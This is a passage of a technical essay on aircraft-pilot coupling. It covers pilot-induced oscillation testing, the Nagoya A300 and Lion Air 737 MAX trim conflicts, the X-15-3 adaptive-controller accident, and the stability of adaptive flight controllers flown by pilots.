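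The National Research Council recommended testing marginal conditions with more than two or three pilots, who should have a range of experience and some training in what to look for. It also wanted simulator sessions to include known and suspected triggers, carefree exploratory flying, and deliberate control reversals at the frequency of a likely PIO. Some organisations had dismissed such tests because "pilots will not (or do not) fly like that". The F-14 case is a good reason to distrust this objection, because the pilot's tripled inputs came from ordinary refuelling technique.

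### The Airbus A320 over Washington

Airlines fly far more landings than any test programme can, so incidents in service provide evidence that testing cannot. On 27 April 1995, a Northwest Airlines A320 was approaching Washington National Airport in gusty wind. At a height of 140 feet it began to roll from side to side, reaching about 15° each way. After about 12 seconds, at less than 50 feet, the crew broke off the approach. The rolling lasted 30 seconds in all, and the aircraft later landed with no injuries or damage.

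The pilot reported an uncommanded roll of 30°. But the flight recorder showed that the control surfaces had worked normally and that the captain had made 12 large, rapid sidestick movements, most of them as far as the stick would go. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the event was consistent with a PIO. The National Research Council thought a gust had probably triggered the oscillation as the captain finished the final turn, and linked it to the aircraft's roll handling at the flap setting in use.

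Airbus already knew about the problem. About ten similar incidents had occurred, all in gusty wind and at the same intermediate flap setting, which crews used to reduce noise. Airbus first recommended full flaps for turbulent landings where possible, then developed a software change that made the aircraft less sensitive to sideways stick movements. It publicised the change widely but did not make clear in its service bulletin how much the handling improved. Neither the French authority nor the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made the change mandatory.

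Some airlines, especially in Europe, installed the new software, but Northwest did not, and its pilots did not know about the flap recommendation. After the Washington incident, Northwest voluntarily changed all its A320s, and the change later became mandatory. By 1997 operators had reported no further problems, which is encouraging, although such incidents were rare even before the change.

In this case earlier incidents had revealed the fault, but the remedy was not properly passed on. Other incidents may never reveal the fault behind them. The National Research Council noted a "curious disconnect" between the oscillations found in nearly every fly-by-wire aircraft during development and their near absence from airline service. Testing may have removed most of the faults, or airlines may not be recognising the oscillations that occur. Airbus, with more than 700 fly-by-wire aircraft in service,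 had identified ten possible PIOs but accepted only three as genuine.

Airline incidents were hard to count because pilots were reluctant to report them and flight recorders captured too little data. Pilots feared punishment, and their colleagues associated PIO with poor airmanship. The oldest type of recorder still in use did not record the positions of the controls, and newer ones took most measurements only once per second. An oscillation with the 777's period moves through about 144° of its cycle in that time, so such a recording cannot show how far the aircraft lagged behind the pilot's control inputs. At ten samples per second, the committee's minimum for analysing a PIO, the oscillation moves about 14° between samples.

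The committee recommended reporting without punishment, routine analysis of flight recordings, and faster data sampling. Airbus had suggested searching routine airline data for signs of PIO, which would also show how often mild oscillations occur.

### Current test guidance

US rules for airliners require an aircraft to be safely controllable without exceptional skill, but do not mention PIO by name. The FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* gives guidance on testing for it. The FAA issued the current edition in May 2018 and amended it in September 2025. Neither that amendment nor a draft second one lists PIO among its subjects, so the 2018 text on PIO appears to remain current. The guide is not legally binding, and manufacturers may propose other ways to show compliance.

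The PIO text itself dates from the late 1990s and calls for at least three test pilots to fly high-gain tasks, mostly in the air. In a capture task, the pilot moves aggressively to a new attitude, such as 5° higher in pitch, and stops there. In a tracking task, the pilot follows a target through an unpredictable sequence that is too long to learn. Testers record accuracy only to check that every pilot is trying, and judge the aircraft by the pilots' ratings of its tendency to oscillate. The text also recommends a gradual build-up for every task, although the F-14 team used that approach and had no warning.

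Manufacturers never fully accepted this guidance, according to the FAA Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Topic 15 Pilot Induced Oscillations Recommendation Report* (2020), and European regulators had nothing comparable. Most new airliners instead followed separate agreements for each project, which are generally not public. A working group of manufacturers, regulators and a pilots' union unanimously proposed a replacement with two parts:

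- Test pilots would watch for PIO throughout the normal certification flights, including changes of control mode and transitions from autopilot to manual flight.
- At least three test pilots would also fly attitude captures followed by precise tracking, and landings that begin out of line with the runway and require a late, aggressive correction.

An aircraft would fail if an oscillation met five conditions. The pilot is actively trying to control the aircraft, the aircraft's response is substantially out of phase with the controls, and the frequency fits a control loop that includes a pilot. The oscillation also lasts more than a couple of cycles and is large enough to matter for the task. The working group thought it was probably impossible to prove absolutely that an aircraft is free of PIO, and held that a simulator test showing no PIO could not settle the question by itself.

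The FAA Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee defines high gain as reacting to errors as quickly and precisely as possible, and advises against moving the controls back and forth just to provoke a response. The National Research Council wanted such deliberate reversals, but for exploratory simulator sessions, where pilots can use any input that might expose a fault. The two methods can coexist because realistic piloting is needed for a fair verdict in a certification test, not for exploration.

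The three cases also reveal gaps in the proposal. It does not expect pilots to fly the dedicated manoeuvres in turbulence, although all the A320 incidents happened in gusty wind. It does not explicitly include attitude tracking after touchdown, which exposed the 777's fault, though a manufacturer could add it. The working group postponed the question of failed systems, although the F-14 flew its tests with a backup module that slowed its tail surfaces. The C-17, a US military transport, had a roll oscillation on its 176th test mission while landing with one hydraulic system out of action.

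Helicopter testing is even less structured. In *Evaluation of Rotorcraft Pilot Induced Oscillations (PIO)*, Jones, Alexander and colleagues (2021) report that test programmes include no formal evaluation for PIO and usually investigate it only after it has appeared. The National Research Council describes an earlier experiment that suggests what such programmes could miss. A pilot had to hover beside a vehicle as it moved 100 metres in 20 seconds. With 0.1 seconds of added delay, the helicopter showed a clear tendency to oscillate and its Cooper-Harper handling rating worsened from 5 to 7, although the standard criterion had predicted adequate handling.

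## Crews and automation working against each other: Nagoya 1994 and Lion Air 2018

In the cases so far, the flight control system was supposed to carry out the pilot's commands, and the problem was how it responded. In two airliner accidents, the automation was set to achieve a target that conflicted with the crew's. These conflicts developed over tens of seconds, more slowly than a pilot-induced oscillation, and both involved the control surfaces on the tail. An airliner's whole tailplane, or stabiliser, can pivot to set the aircraft's long-term pitch balance, an adjustment called trim. The elevator, a smaller surface hinged to the back of the stabiliser, follows the pilot's control column and makes quicker corrections. A pilot can therefore hold the elevator one way while a computer moves the stabiliser the other way.

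### China Airlines Flight 140

On the evening of 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R, was flying the approach to Nagoya, Japan, by hand. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally moved the go-around lever, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission. The lever was just below the knob of the thrust lever and moved in the same direction as a pilot's fingers when gripping that knob. A go-around is an abandoned landing, so moving the lever increased thrust and switched the automatic flight system to a mode for climbing away.

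The captain noticed and told the first officer to disengage it. The crew still intended to land but never managed to leave go-around mode, which required selecting new modes for both vertical and sideways guidance. Pressing the button for landing mode was not enough. Thirteen seconds after the lever moved, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots, perhaps to help return to the glide path. The investigators could not establish which pilot it was. The autopilots went into go-around mode and began to trim the nose up, while the first officer, on the captain's instructions, kept pushing it down.

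On this aircraft, a firm push on the control wheel overrode the autopilot's control of the elevator but not its control of the stabiliser. The two surfaces therefore moved in opposite directions:

| Seconds after the lever moved | Event | Stabiliser (more negative is more nose-up) | Elevator, nose-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | A pilot engages the autopilots | −5.3° | 3.5° |
| about 31 | Stabiliser nears its limit | −12.3° | 8.5° |
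| 52 | Thrust rises automatically | −12.3° | 9.9° |
| 58 | Captain takes control | −12.3° | close to its limit |

The first officer also pressed his trim switch three times, apparently to relieve the force on the wheel. The switch had no effect while the autopilots were engaged.

### Why each correction enlarged the other

A simplified model shows how the conflict grew. Let θ be the aircraft's pitch angle, θ_a the angle the autopilot needs for its climb and θ_p the lower angle the pilot wants. Let s be the stabiliser's nose-up movement. If the autopilot keeps trimming for as long as an error remains, then

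ds/dt = k·(θ_a − θ)

The pilot pushes until the pitch angle is right for the landing, so θ stays close to θ_p. The stabiliser then keeps moving at a rate of k·(θ_a − θ_p), and the pilot has to push the elevator further and further to hold the pitch angle. Holding the nose down preserves the error that drives the autopilot, and the autopilot's trimming creates the force that the pilot has to oppose. Both corrections grow until a surface reaches its limit.

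The stabiliser, including the elevators, had about three times the area of the elevators alone, so each degree of its movement had considerably more effect than a degree of elevator. While the stabiliser moved 7.0° nose-up, the first officer added only 5.0° of nose-down elevator. He made up part of the difference by reducing thrust, which also tends to lower the nose. For a while the aircraft descended at about 1,000 feet per minute, and its pitch angle fell to 1.2°. Then the nose began to rise, although he was still pushing the control column forward.

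The crew had some reason to think that pushing on the wheel would work. The A300-600 had a separate function that let pilots help the autopilot by applying force to the wheel while the autopilot captured the approach path. The captain had also flown the Boeing 747, and the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission thought he might have expected to override the autopilot as he could on that aircraft. The manual described the override as protection against a faulty autopilot and warned pilots not to override one that was working normally, but it gave no clear test for telling whether the autopilot was faulty.

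### Disconnection out of trim

The first officer disconnected the autopilots 44 seconds after the lever moved. This stopped the automatic trimming but left the stabiliser at −12.3°. "I still cannot push it down," he told the captain. Eight seconds after the disconnection, the aircraft's angle of attack passed 11.5°, and a function called alpha floor increased the thrust to prevent a stall. With the stabiliser so far out of position, the extra thrust drove the nose up.

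The elevator can hold the nose down only while its remaining effect exceeds that of the thrust. If we leave out the airframe's own tendency to return to steady flight, this requires

c·T < (b·e_max − a·s)·V²

where T is thrust, e_max the elevator's nose-down limit and V airspeed, and a, b and c measure how strongly the stabiliser, the elevator and the thrust turn the aircraft. The forces on the tail grow with the square of the speed. A stabiliser far out of trim leaves little in the brackets, and losing speed reduces it further. Alpha floor raised T when the right-hand side was already small.

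The captain took control 58 seconds after the lever moved. He pushed the wheel fully forward and briefly reduced thrust, apparently still hoping to land. When the nose kept rising, he decided to go around and increased the thrust again.

The commission listed three ways to bring the nose down: push the wheel, restore the trim or reduce thrust. In the formula, these change e, s and T respectively. The captain had already used all the available elevator. He pressed the trim switch only intermittently, which suggested to the investigators that he did not know the stabiliser's position. He also seems to have hesitated to reduce thrust while the aircraft was climbing steeply and losing speed.

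The pitch angle rose from 21.5° to 40.3° in nine seconds and reached a maximum of 52.6°. The aircraft stalled and hit the ground 100 seconds after the first officer moved the go-around lever. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

### Lion Air Flight 610

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the sea about 11 minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The automation involved was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that trims the nose down during manual flight when the measured angle of attack is high and the flaps (wing panels that provide extra lift at low speed) are retracted. MCAS got its data from only one angle-of-attack sensor, which was faulty, according to a summary by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019).

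The full report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), gives a difference of about 21° between the left and right sensors (18° and −3° at one point) from the take-off run to the end of the recording. The captain's control column shook for most of the flight, which normally warns that a stall is near. The two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. The flight manual and the crew's training contained nothing about MCAS.

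The repeated cycle began at 23:25:27 UTC, just as the flaps finished retracting. MCAS trimmed the nose down until the captain interrupted it with the trim switch on his control wheel. He trimmed the nose back up and released the switch, and a few seconds later MCAS started again. The captain asked the first officer to take control 5 minutes and 21 seconds after the first activation. KNKT's timeline contains 21 activations before that request. On average, a cycle lasted about 16 seconds. MCAS trimmed down for about 5 seconds, the captain trimmed up for about 6, and then there was a pause of about 5.

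The pause lasted between four and six seconds in 18 of the 20 intervals between activations. It was this regular because MCAS could act again once the pilot had stopped trimming for five seconds, if the measured angle of attack was still too high. The 21° sensor error kept the measured angle too high however well the captain trimmed. Each of his corrections therefore undid the last activation and started the countdown to the next.

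Even so, the captain kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. The recorded trim during this period ranged from about 4.5 to 6.3 units, where a lower number means more nose-down trim. Meanwhile, the first officer was answering air traffic control, calling a flight attendant, and searching for and reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which dealt with the conflicting displays but not the trim.

### A handover to the first officer

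At 23:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take control, and six seconds later he replied, "I have control." The timeline records no explanation of the repeated trimming. The automatic trim moved the nose down five more times before the recording ended, 60 seconds after the reply. The first four were these:

| Start of automatic nose-down trim (UTC) | Duration | Trim setting afterwards (units) | First officer's nose-up trim before the next activation |
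|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 s | 3.4 | 1 s |
| 23:31:15 | about 3 s | 2.9 | 5 s, in two parts |
| 23:31:27 | 8 s | 1.3 | 2 s |
| 23:31:43 | 4 s | 0.3 | 2 s |

The timeline describes the first of these only as automatic trim, without naming MCAS. In total, the system trimmed down for about 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed up for 10. The captain had trimmed up for about 122 seconds, while MCAS had trimmed down for about 96.

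The first officer was also pulling hard on the control column. The recorded force rose from 65 to 82 and then 93 pounds (29, 37 and 42 kilograms). As at Nagoya, a pilot was using the elevator to counter the stabiliser, but with the directions reversed. By the last few seconds, the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

The captain had been countering the trim for more than five minutes, while the first officer had about one minute to discover what the captain had been doing, so these figures do not show that the captain was the better pilot. While the first officer was flying, the captain was on the radio, reporting the conflicting altitudes and asking for other traffic to stay clear. When the first officer warned him that the aircraft was flying down, he answered that it was OK.

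An earlier handover had also failed to pass on the problem. Engineers in Denpasar had replaced the left sensor before the aircraft's previous flight. MCAS activated during that flight, and the crew stopped it by switching off the electric trim. Their log entry reported disagreements in speed and altitude and a pressure warning light, but not the automatic trimming. Engineers in Jakarta addressed the reported symptoms and released the aircraft. KNKT found that the cockpit recording contained no discussion of the logged problems before Flight 610 took off.

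### Why neither was a pilot-induced oscillation

At Nagoya, the stabiliser and elevator moved further in opposite directions until the elevator was close to its limit, and then the nose rose out of control. Lag was not essential, because two controllers with different targets would have opposed each other even if both had responded instantly. The accident was a divergence, so it belongs to the wider class of aircraft-pilot coupling rather than pilot-induced oscillation. The National Research Council's 1997 review of such coupling found very few non-oscillatory events.

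The trim on Lion Air Flight 610 swung back and forth in a rhythm set by MCAS's five-second reset and by how long MCAS and the pilot each trimmed. In a PIO, the pilot's reactions and the aircraft's response set the rhythm. The National Research Council makes a similar distinction for "stick pumping", in which a pilot deliberately moves the stick back and forth to feel out the controls. The aircraft oscillates, but its response does not determine the frequency. Lion Air's cycle was also slow, at about 0.4 radians per second, compared with 2 to 10 for most PIOs. A pilot can often stop a PIO by reacting less, but on Flight 610 shorter trim corrections let the nose-down trim accumulate.

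In both accidents, as in PIO, two controllers acted on the aircraft's pitch, and neither had adequate information about what the other was doing. The autopilots at Nagoya had no input for the crew's decision to land, so they responded to the first officer's push only as a departure from the planned climb. MCAS paused when the pilot trimmed, but its software did not treat 21 consecutive corrections as evidence that its sensor might be wrong.

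The crews did have some information about the automation. At Nagoya, the display showed go-around mode, and the captain mentioned it twice. Indicators showed the stabiliser's position, and trim wheels with white markings turned beside the pilots as it moved. But these were not always in the pilots' field of view, and the cockpit was dark. The crew could also know the mode without knowing that pushing on the control wheel would make the autopilot trim further against them.

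### The danger of a sudden takeover

A controller that holds an aircraft steady can hide how much correction the aircraft needs. The pilot who takes over sees a fairly normal flight path, but not the growing trim or repeated inputs that maintain it. If those corrections stop, the imbalance appears all at once, while the new pilot is still flying as if the aircraft were in balance.

At Roselawn, the autopilot hid the effect of ice. At Nagoya, the autopilots put the aircraft out of balance, and the first officer's push hid much of the effect. On Flight 610, the captain's trimming hid the problem and kept the aircraft controllable, so the first officer took over an aircraft that still seemed to be flying level.

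Disconnecting the automation is therefore only part of a safe takeover. At Nagoya, it left the pilot with the stabiliser position the autopilots had set. On Flight 610, cutting off electric trim would have stopped MCAS, but the crew would still have had to correct any remaining imbalance with the manual trim wheel. The pilot taking over needs to know the current trim and what the previous controller was doing to hold the aircraft steady, preferably before that controller stops.

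### What the designers changed

Before the Nagoya crash, three other incidents, in 1985, 1989 and 1991, had also ended with an aircraft badly out of trim after a pilot and the automatic flight system opposed each other. In June 1993, Airbus offered a modification that disconnected the autopilot in go-around mode if the aircraft was above 400 feet and a pilot pushed or pulled the control column with more than 15 kilograms of force. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that the modification would have prevented the out-of-trim condition on Flight 140.

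Airbus had recommended the modification but not made it mandatory, classing it as "recommended". China Airlines decided to install it when its flight control computers next needed repair, but none needed repair before the accident. The investigators concluded that Airbus had not explained the reasons for the change clearly enough and that the French authorities should have acted sooner. China Airlines had modified its fleet by September 1994, and French and US regulators made the change mandatory.

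The modification stopped the conflict before much trim could build up, but it did not cover every case. If a pilot resisted the autopilot during a go-around below 400 feet, the stabiliser could still move against the pilot's input. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1994) therefore recommended that a sufficiently strong pilot input disconnect the autopilot at any height and in any mode.

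It also wanted a clear alert whenever the stabiliser moved. The A300-600's original design included this alert as a sound in both manual and automatic flight. The British regulator asked Airbus to reduce excessive warnings during automatic landings, and Airbus removed the sound for all autopilot flight. The Japanese investigators thought a continuous warning would have alerted the crew to the moving stabiliser or led them to suspect a fault.

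The first response to the Lion Air crash was to give pilots instructions. In November 2018, the FAA ordered operators to add a procedure for recognising unwanted nose-down trim and switching off the electric trim. On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed, this time in Ethiopia, after receiving false angle-of-attack data.

Boeing then changed the software, and in November 2020 the FAA made the new version a condition for returning the aircraft to service. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree substantially, as they did throughout Flight 610. It can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, which removes the repeated cycle. Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that a pilot can still control pitch with the column alone.

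## Aircraft whose controllers adapt while the pilot does

MCAS repeatedly trimmed the nose down because its rules stayed the same throughout the flight. An adaptive controller changes its own parameters in flight, based on how the aircraft has been responding. If damage halves the effect of the control surfaces, an adaptive controller can gradually increase its commands, whereas a fixed one would keep sending commands suited to the undamaged aircraft. But the pilot is also adapting, and has to do so while the aircraft's response is still changing.

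The fatal crash of an X-15 on 15 November 1967 has shaped the discussion of such systems. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

### The X-15's self-adjusting gain

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that a B-52 bomber carried up and released. It reached Mach 6.7 and, on another flight, an altitude of 354,200 feet (108 kilometres). Control surfaces that are powerful in dense air have almost no effect at the top of such a flight, so no single gain suits the whole flight. Two of the three X-15s had gains that the pilot could select. The third, the X-15-3, had the MH-96, a controller that set its own gains.

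The MH-96 compared how fast the aircraft was rotating with how fast a simple model of good behaviour would rotate, and multiplied the difference by a gain to get a correction. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstruct the rule that changed this gain:

y = |G·δ| − k

Here δ is the correction, G is a filter that passes only oscillations near 0.5 hertz, where instability was most likely to appear, and k is the largest oscillation the designers would accept. The controller lowered the gain when y was positive and raised it when y was negative. This kept the gain as high as possible without a sustained oscillation, which gave good performance but left the automatic loop with little gain margin. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two aircraft, especially during re-entry, when conditions changed fastest.

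Under the rule, the absence of oscillation meant that the gain could safely rise. In very thin air the surfaces barely move the aircraft, so no oscillation appears and the gain climbs. The gain then has to fall quickly as the aircraft descends into denser air. In a standard atmosphere, the air at 65,000 feet is about 12 times as dense as at 118,000 feet, and the X-15-3 fell through roughly that range in its last 24 seconds. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reports that the MH-96 was also known to go into a limit cycle near maximum gain, a self-sustaining oscillation that settles at a constant size, often because an actuator has reached a limit.

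### The last flight of the X-15-3

The pilot, Major Michael Adams of the US Air Force, had a full schedule of experiments. One of them used a probe on the right wingtip, driven by a commercial electric motor. NASA (2015) explains that the probe had flown before at lower altitudes without trouble, but that in thin air a high-voltage part of the motor began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical systems. Barshi and colleagues give the times of the main events:

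| Seconds after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 60 | Arcing begins at about 90,000 feet and continues for nearly three minutes |
| 81 | Adams reports warning lights for the flight data computer and instruments |
| 87 | He switches the main attitude display to a mode for precise tracking |
| 93–113 | He rocks the wings for an experiment, and the aircraft starts drifting to the right |
| 141 | He reports losing the automatic pitch and roll damping |
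| 178 | He starts controlling the thrusters directly, with the left-hand stick |
| 234 | He reports a spin |
| 263 | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an inverted dive |
| 270 | The MH-96 goes into a limit cycle |
| 287 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The same attitude instrument served two purposes, depending on its mode. Adams had selected the less common mode himself, but 91 seconds later, when he moved to the left-hand stick, his responses were consistent with reading the instrument as if it were in the normal mode. He did not correct the growing yaw error. NASA names the instrument's lack of a mode indication as a primary contributing factor. The instrument panels of the three X-15s had also come to differ over the years as engineers added and moved switches.

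Controllers on the ground had better evidence of trouble than they passed on to Adams. Their data became erratic when the arcing began, and one of them reported that Adams seemed to have a control problem. Yet 36 seconds before Adams reported the spin, the flight controller told him he was in "real good shape".

### How much of the loss adaptation explains

The adaptive controller probably did not start the accident, but it did much to make it fatal. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing triggered the loss of control and that Adams could not reliably control the aircraft while the arcing lasted. They attribute the aircraft's destruction to structural loads from the limit cycle, an oscillation that swung the control surfaces to the ends of their travel at their maximum speed of 26° per second. The oscillation also prevented a recovery from the dive.

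Adams was supposed to switch off the MH-96 when he started using the left-hand stick, and the evidence indicates that he forgot. The limit cycle probably would not have happened with the controller off. But he was under an extremely heavy workload, and the design let a fault in the controller interfere with the pilot's own control.

The original accident board suggested that Adams was susceptible to spatial disorientation, in which a pilot's senses give a false impression of the aircraft's motion. Barshi and colleagues treat this as speculation. They found no evidence that disorientation affected him during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres, though it could still have done so in the minute before the spin. The misread display explains the uncorrected yaw at least as well. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, also stress that electrical, control and instrument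 failures substantially affected Adams's decisions.

Dydek and colleagues examined the controller's part in the accident. They simulated the electrical disturbance by having the right-hand surface that controlled pitch and roll suddenly lose 80% of its effectiveness. The simulated X-15 drifted about 15° in heading, entered a spinning dive and developed a limit cycle, much as the real one had. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing rocking or Adams's recovery from the spin. An 80% loss is therefore enough to cause something like the accident, but the match cannot show that the real surface lost that much effectiveness.

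In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, and the simulated aircraft recovered and completed its flight. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. The result is good evidence that adaptation can save an aircraft after a severe control failure, but the conclusion goes too far. The design assumes that faults reduce control effectiveness, and that is the kind of fault they simulated. An automatic loop that followed the planned path replaced the pilot, so the simulation left out human errors such as misreading a display or forgetting a switch. The controller also accommodates limits on how far the control surfaces can move, but in the real limit cycle the surfaces were also moving as fast as they could.

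By the time of the limit cycle, the X-15-3's automatic loop was oscillating by itself, so this was not a clear case of the pilot and controller upsetting each other as both adapted. NASA's reviewers explained the limit cycle with describing functions, a classical technique that approximates a nonlinear part by its average effect on a sine wave. Jeb Orr, one of the reviewers, said that designers relying only on simulation might have missed the case.

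### Model reference adaptive control in steps

Later designers wanted adaptive control with a proof of stability. Model reference adaptive control is designed to make a damaged aircraft respond like a chosen mathematical model. A simple example is a roll axis with one adaptive parameter.

1. **Reference model.** The designer specifies how the aircraft ought to roll. If r is the roll rate the pilot commands and p_m the model's roll rate, then dp_m/dt = −ω·p_m + ω·r, where ω sets how quickly the model responds.
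2. **Error.** The controller subtracts the model's roll rate from the measured one: e = p − p_m.
3. **Correction.** Suppose damage has removed an unknown amount D of the aircraft's natural damping. The controller holds an estimate, D_est, and adds an artificial damping of −D_est·p.
4. **Parameter update.** The estimate changes according to dD_est/dt = Γ·e·p, where Γ is the learning rate.

If the aircraft is rolling right faster than the model, e and p are both positive, so the estimate rises and the controller adds damping. The stability proof uses a single quantity that combines the tracking error with the error in the estimate:

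V = e² + (D_est − D)²/Γ

Substituting the equations above gives dV/dt = −2ω·e². This is never positive, so V cannot increase and neither error can grow without bound. The result holds for any positive learning rate.

The update contains the roll rate p, so the estimate changes only while the aircraft is rolling. The controller therefore has not yet adapted to a failure when the pilot begins the first manoeuvre after it.

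The learning rate Γ also affects how smoothly the controller adapts. If the roll rate p is roughly steady, the tracking error behaves like a damped oscillator with frequency p·√Γ and damping ratio ω/(2p·√Γ). With ω = 2 per second and Γ = 0.01, a roll rate of 10° per second gives a damping ratio of 1, and the error dies away without oscillating. At 40° per second, the ratio is 0.25 and the error oscillates at 4 radians per second, within the typical frequency range of pilot-induced oscillations. A more aggressive pilot therefore makes the controller respond faster and with less damping, even at the same learning rate.

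### Simple and complex adaptation in an F/A-18

NASA tried three versions of this method on a modified F/A-18 fighter. In 2009 it had asked researchers and manufacturers what adaptive control most needed, and they said simple algorithms, which are easier to verify, and research on harmful interactions with the pilot, including PIO. *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, by Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, describes the three designs. Each was added to a fixed controller, and the pilot could switch it on as an emergency system.

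The simplest version had in effect one adaptive parameter for pitch and one for roll. In simulation it handled lost damping, the fault it could represent exactly, very well. It did badly with other kinds of fault and with rapid pilot commands. In those cases the parameter could not remove all of the error, and the remaining error kept driving the parameter further. The control surfaces reached their rate limits and the loop became unstable. Hanson and colleagues call this over-adaptation.

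The stability proof did not rule this out because it assumes that the parameter can represent the fault and that the control surfaces carry out every command. Once a surface saturates, the aircraft falls behind the model for a reason that no parameter value can correct, but the update rule still adjusts the parameter in response to the error.

The next version added two safeguards. The first, normalisation, slows learning when the aircraft is moving fast. In the roll example, it would replace Γ with Γ/(1 + N·p²). With N = 0.01, the oscillation at 40° per second slows from 4 to about 1 radian per second and its damping ratio returns to about 1. The second, an extra term, damps oscillations in the parameters and restrains their growth. The most complex version also had a separate parameter in each axis for disturbances that are not proportional to motion in that axis, such as a pitching motion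 caused by rolling.

*Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, by Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues, reports flights in which that extra parameter mattered. The team simulated one failure in which sideways stick movements also commanded pitch, and another in which the left half of the tail was stuck. The pilots flew two aircraft lengths, about 112 feet (34 metres), behind another aircraft. They had to line up a mark on their display with its wingtip and hold it there for 10 to 15 seconds. Keeping the mark there for 80% of the time counted as desired performance, and 50% as adequate.

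With the fixed controller, the coupling between stick and pitch put the aircraft in Level 2, where the pilot can do the task but must work harder or accept less precision. With the most complex adaptive controller, the aircraft returned to Level 1, where handling is satisfactory without improvement. Adaptation also made the stuck tail surface easier to manage. Ratings and performance generally improved as the researchers made the controller more complex.

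These results favour adaptation, but only three pilots flew the coupling failure and only two flew the stuck surface. The pilots also knew the failure was coming, because they pressed a button to start it, pressed it again to switch on the adaptive controller, and then began the task. A pilot in a real emergency might still be using the control movements of the healthy aircraft when the controller's parameters began to change. The flights tested whether adaptation helps a prepared pilot, but they did not test whether the first few seconds of adaptation could trigger an oscillation.

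Engineers also had to change how they measured the aircraft. The usual method sweeps the stick through a range of frequencies and records the response, but the adaptive controller's parameters may differ between a sweep and a real task. Freezing the parameters does not solve the problem, because the way they change is part of the aircraft's behaviour. Schaefer and colleagues therefore measured coupling during real tasks. They also recorded how each pilot moved the stick, noting that the pilot "is also an adaptive controller".

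At the time of the flights, the FAA had not certified any adaptive controller for commercial aircraft. Certification requires evidence that a controller behaves properly in every situation. The simplest design was attractive because it would have been the easiest to analyse, but it was also the one that over-adapted.

NASA made a different compromise for its Space Launch System rocket. A fixed controller provides most of the control, and an adaptive part raises the gain when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude and lowers it when unwanted oscillations appear. The design borrows from the X-15, but the designers kept the algorithm simple and tied it to conventional stability margins. In 2013 they tested it on the same F/A-18, whose computers made it pitch like the rocket through more than 100 simulated ascents. Part of the case for adaptation was a review of launch vehicle data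 from 1990 to 2002, which found that advanced guidance and control might have mitigated over 40% of the failures that stemmed from other malfunctions.

### A stable controller in an unstable loop

The proof for model reference adaptive control treats the pilot's command as an external input, but in flight the command depends on how the aircraft is moving. Habboush and Yildiz (2022) write in *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* that several flight tests have shown unfavourable interactions between pilots and adaptive controllers.

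The analysis begins with the controller alone. The stops on the stick keep the pilot's command within bounds, and as long as the command is bounded, the difference between the aircraft and its reference model shrinks to zero. The pilot is then in effect flying the reference model, so the loop settles only if the pilot and the reference model are stable together.

A small calculation shows what this requires. Suppose the reference model reaches a commanded roll rate with a time constant T. The pilot corrects bank angle, commanding K degrees per second of roll for each degree of error, after a delay of τ seconds. Roll rate accumulates into bank angle, which contributes 90° of lag, so the loop is at its stability limit at the frequency ω where

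arctan(ωT) + ωτ = 90°

The largest gain the pilot can use without a growing oscillation is then

K_max = ω·√(1 + ω²T²)

| Time constant of the reference model | Pilot's delay | Frequency at the limit | Largest stable pilot gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 s | 0.3 s | 2.8 rad/s | 3.7 |
| 0.33 s | 0.5 s | 2.0 rad/s | 2.4 |
| 0.10 s | 0.3 s | 4.0 rad/s | 4.3 |
| 0.10 s | 0.5 s | 2.6 rad/s | 2.7 |

The 0.33-second time constant is the value Dydek and colleagues give for the roll axis of the MH-96. The condition does not include the learning rate or the size of the failure, so better adaptation cannot compensate for a reference model that is too slow for the pilot's delay. The learning rate matters earlier, because it affects how long the pilot has to fly an aircraft that does not yet behave like the reference model.

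If the pilot's gain is above the limit, the swings grow until the stick reaches its stops. The proof still holds, so every signal stays within bounds and the aircraft follows its reference model more and more closely while both oscillate with the pilot. A sustained PIO is bounded, so proving that every signal stays bounded does not rule one out.

### Two corrections for one fault

The calculation above assumes a pilot with a fixed gain. A real pilot who finds the aircraft sluggish will soon start moving the stick further. If a failure halves the effect of the controls, the pilot can restore the original response by doubling the stick movements, and the controller can restore it by doubling the commands to the surfaces. If both do so, the loop gain becomes twice its original value, which exceeds the typical gain margin of 1.5.

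Whether they overshoot in this way depends on how quickly each notices the effect of the other's changes. Let z be the remaining shortfall in the loop's gain, on a logarithmic scale so that the two sets of changes add up. The pilot corrects it at a rate a and the controller at a rate b, and both respond to the shortfall as it was d seconds ago:

dz/dt = −(a + b)·z(t − d)

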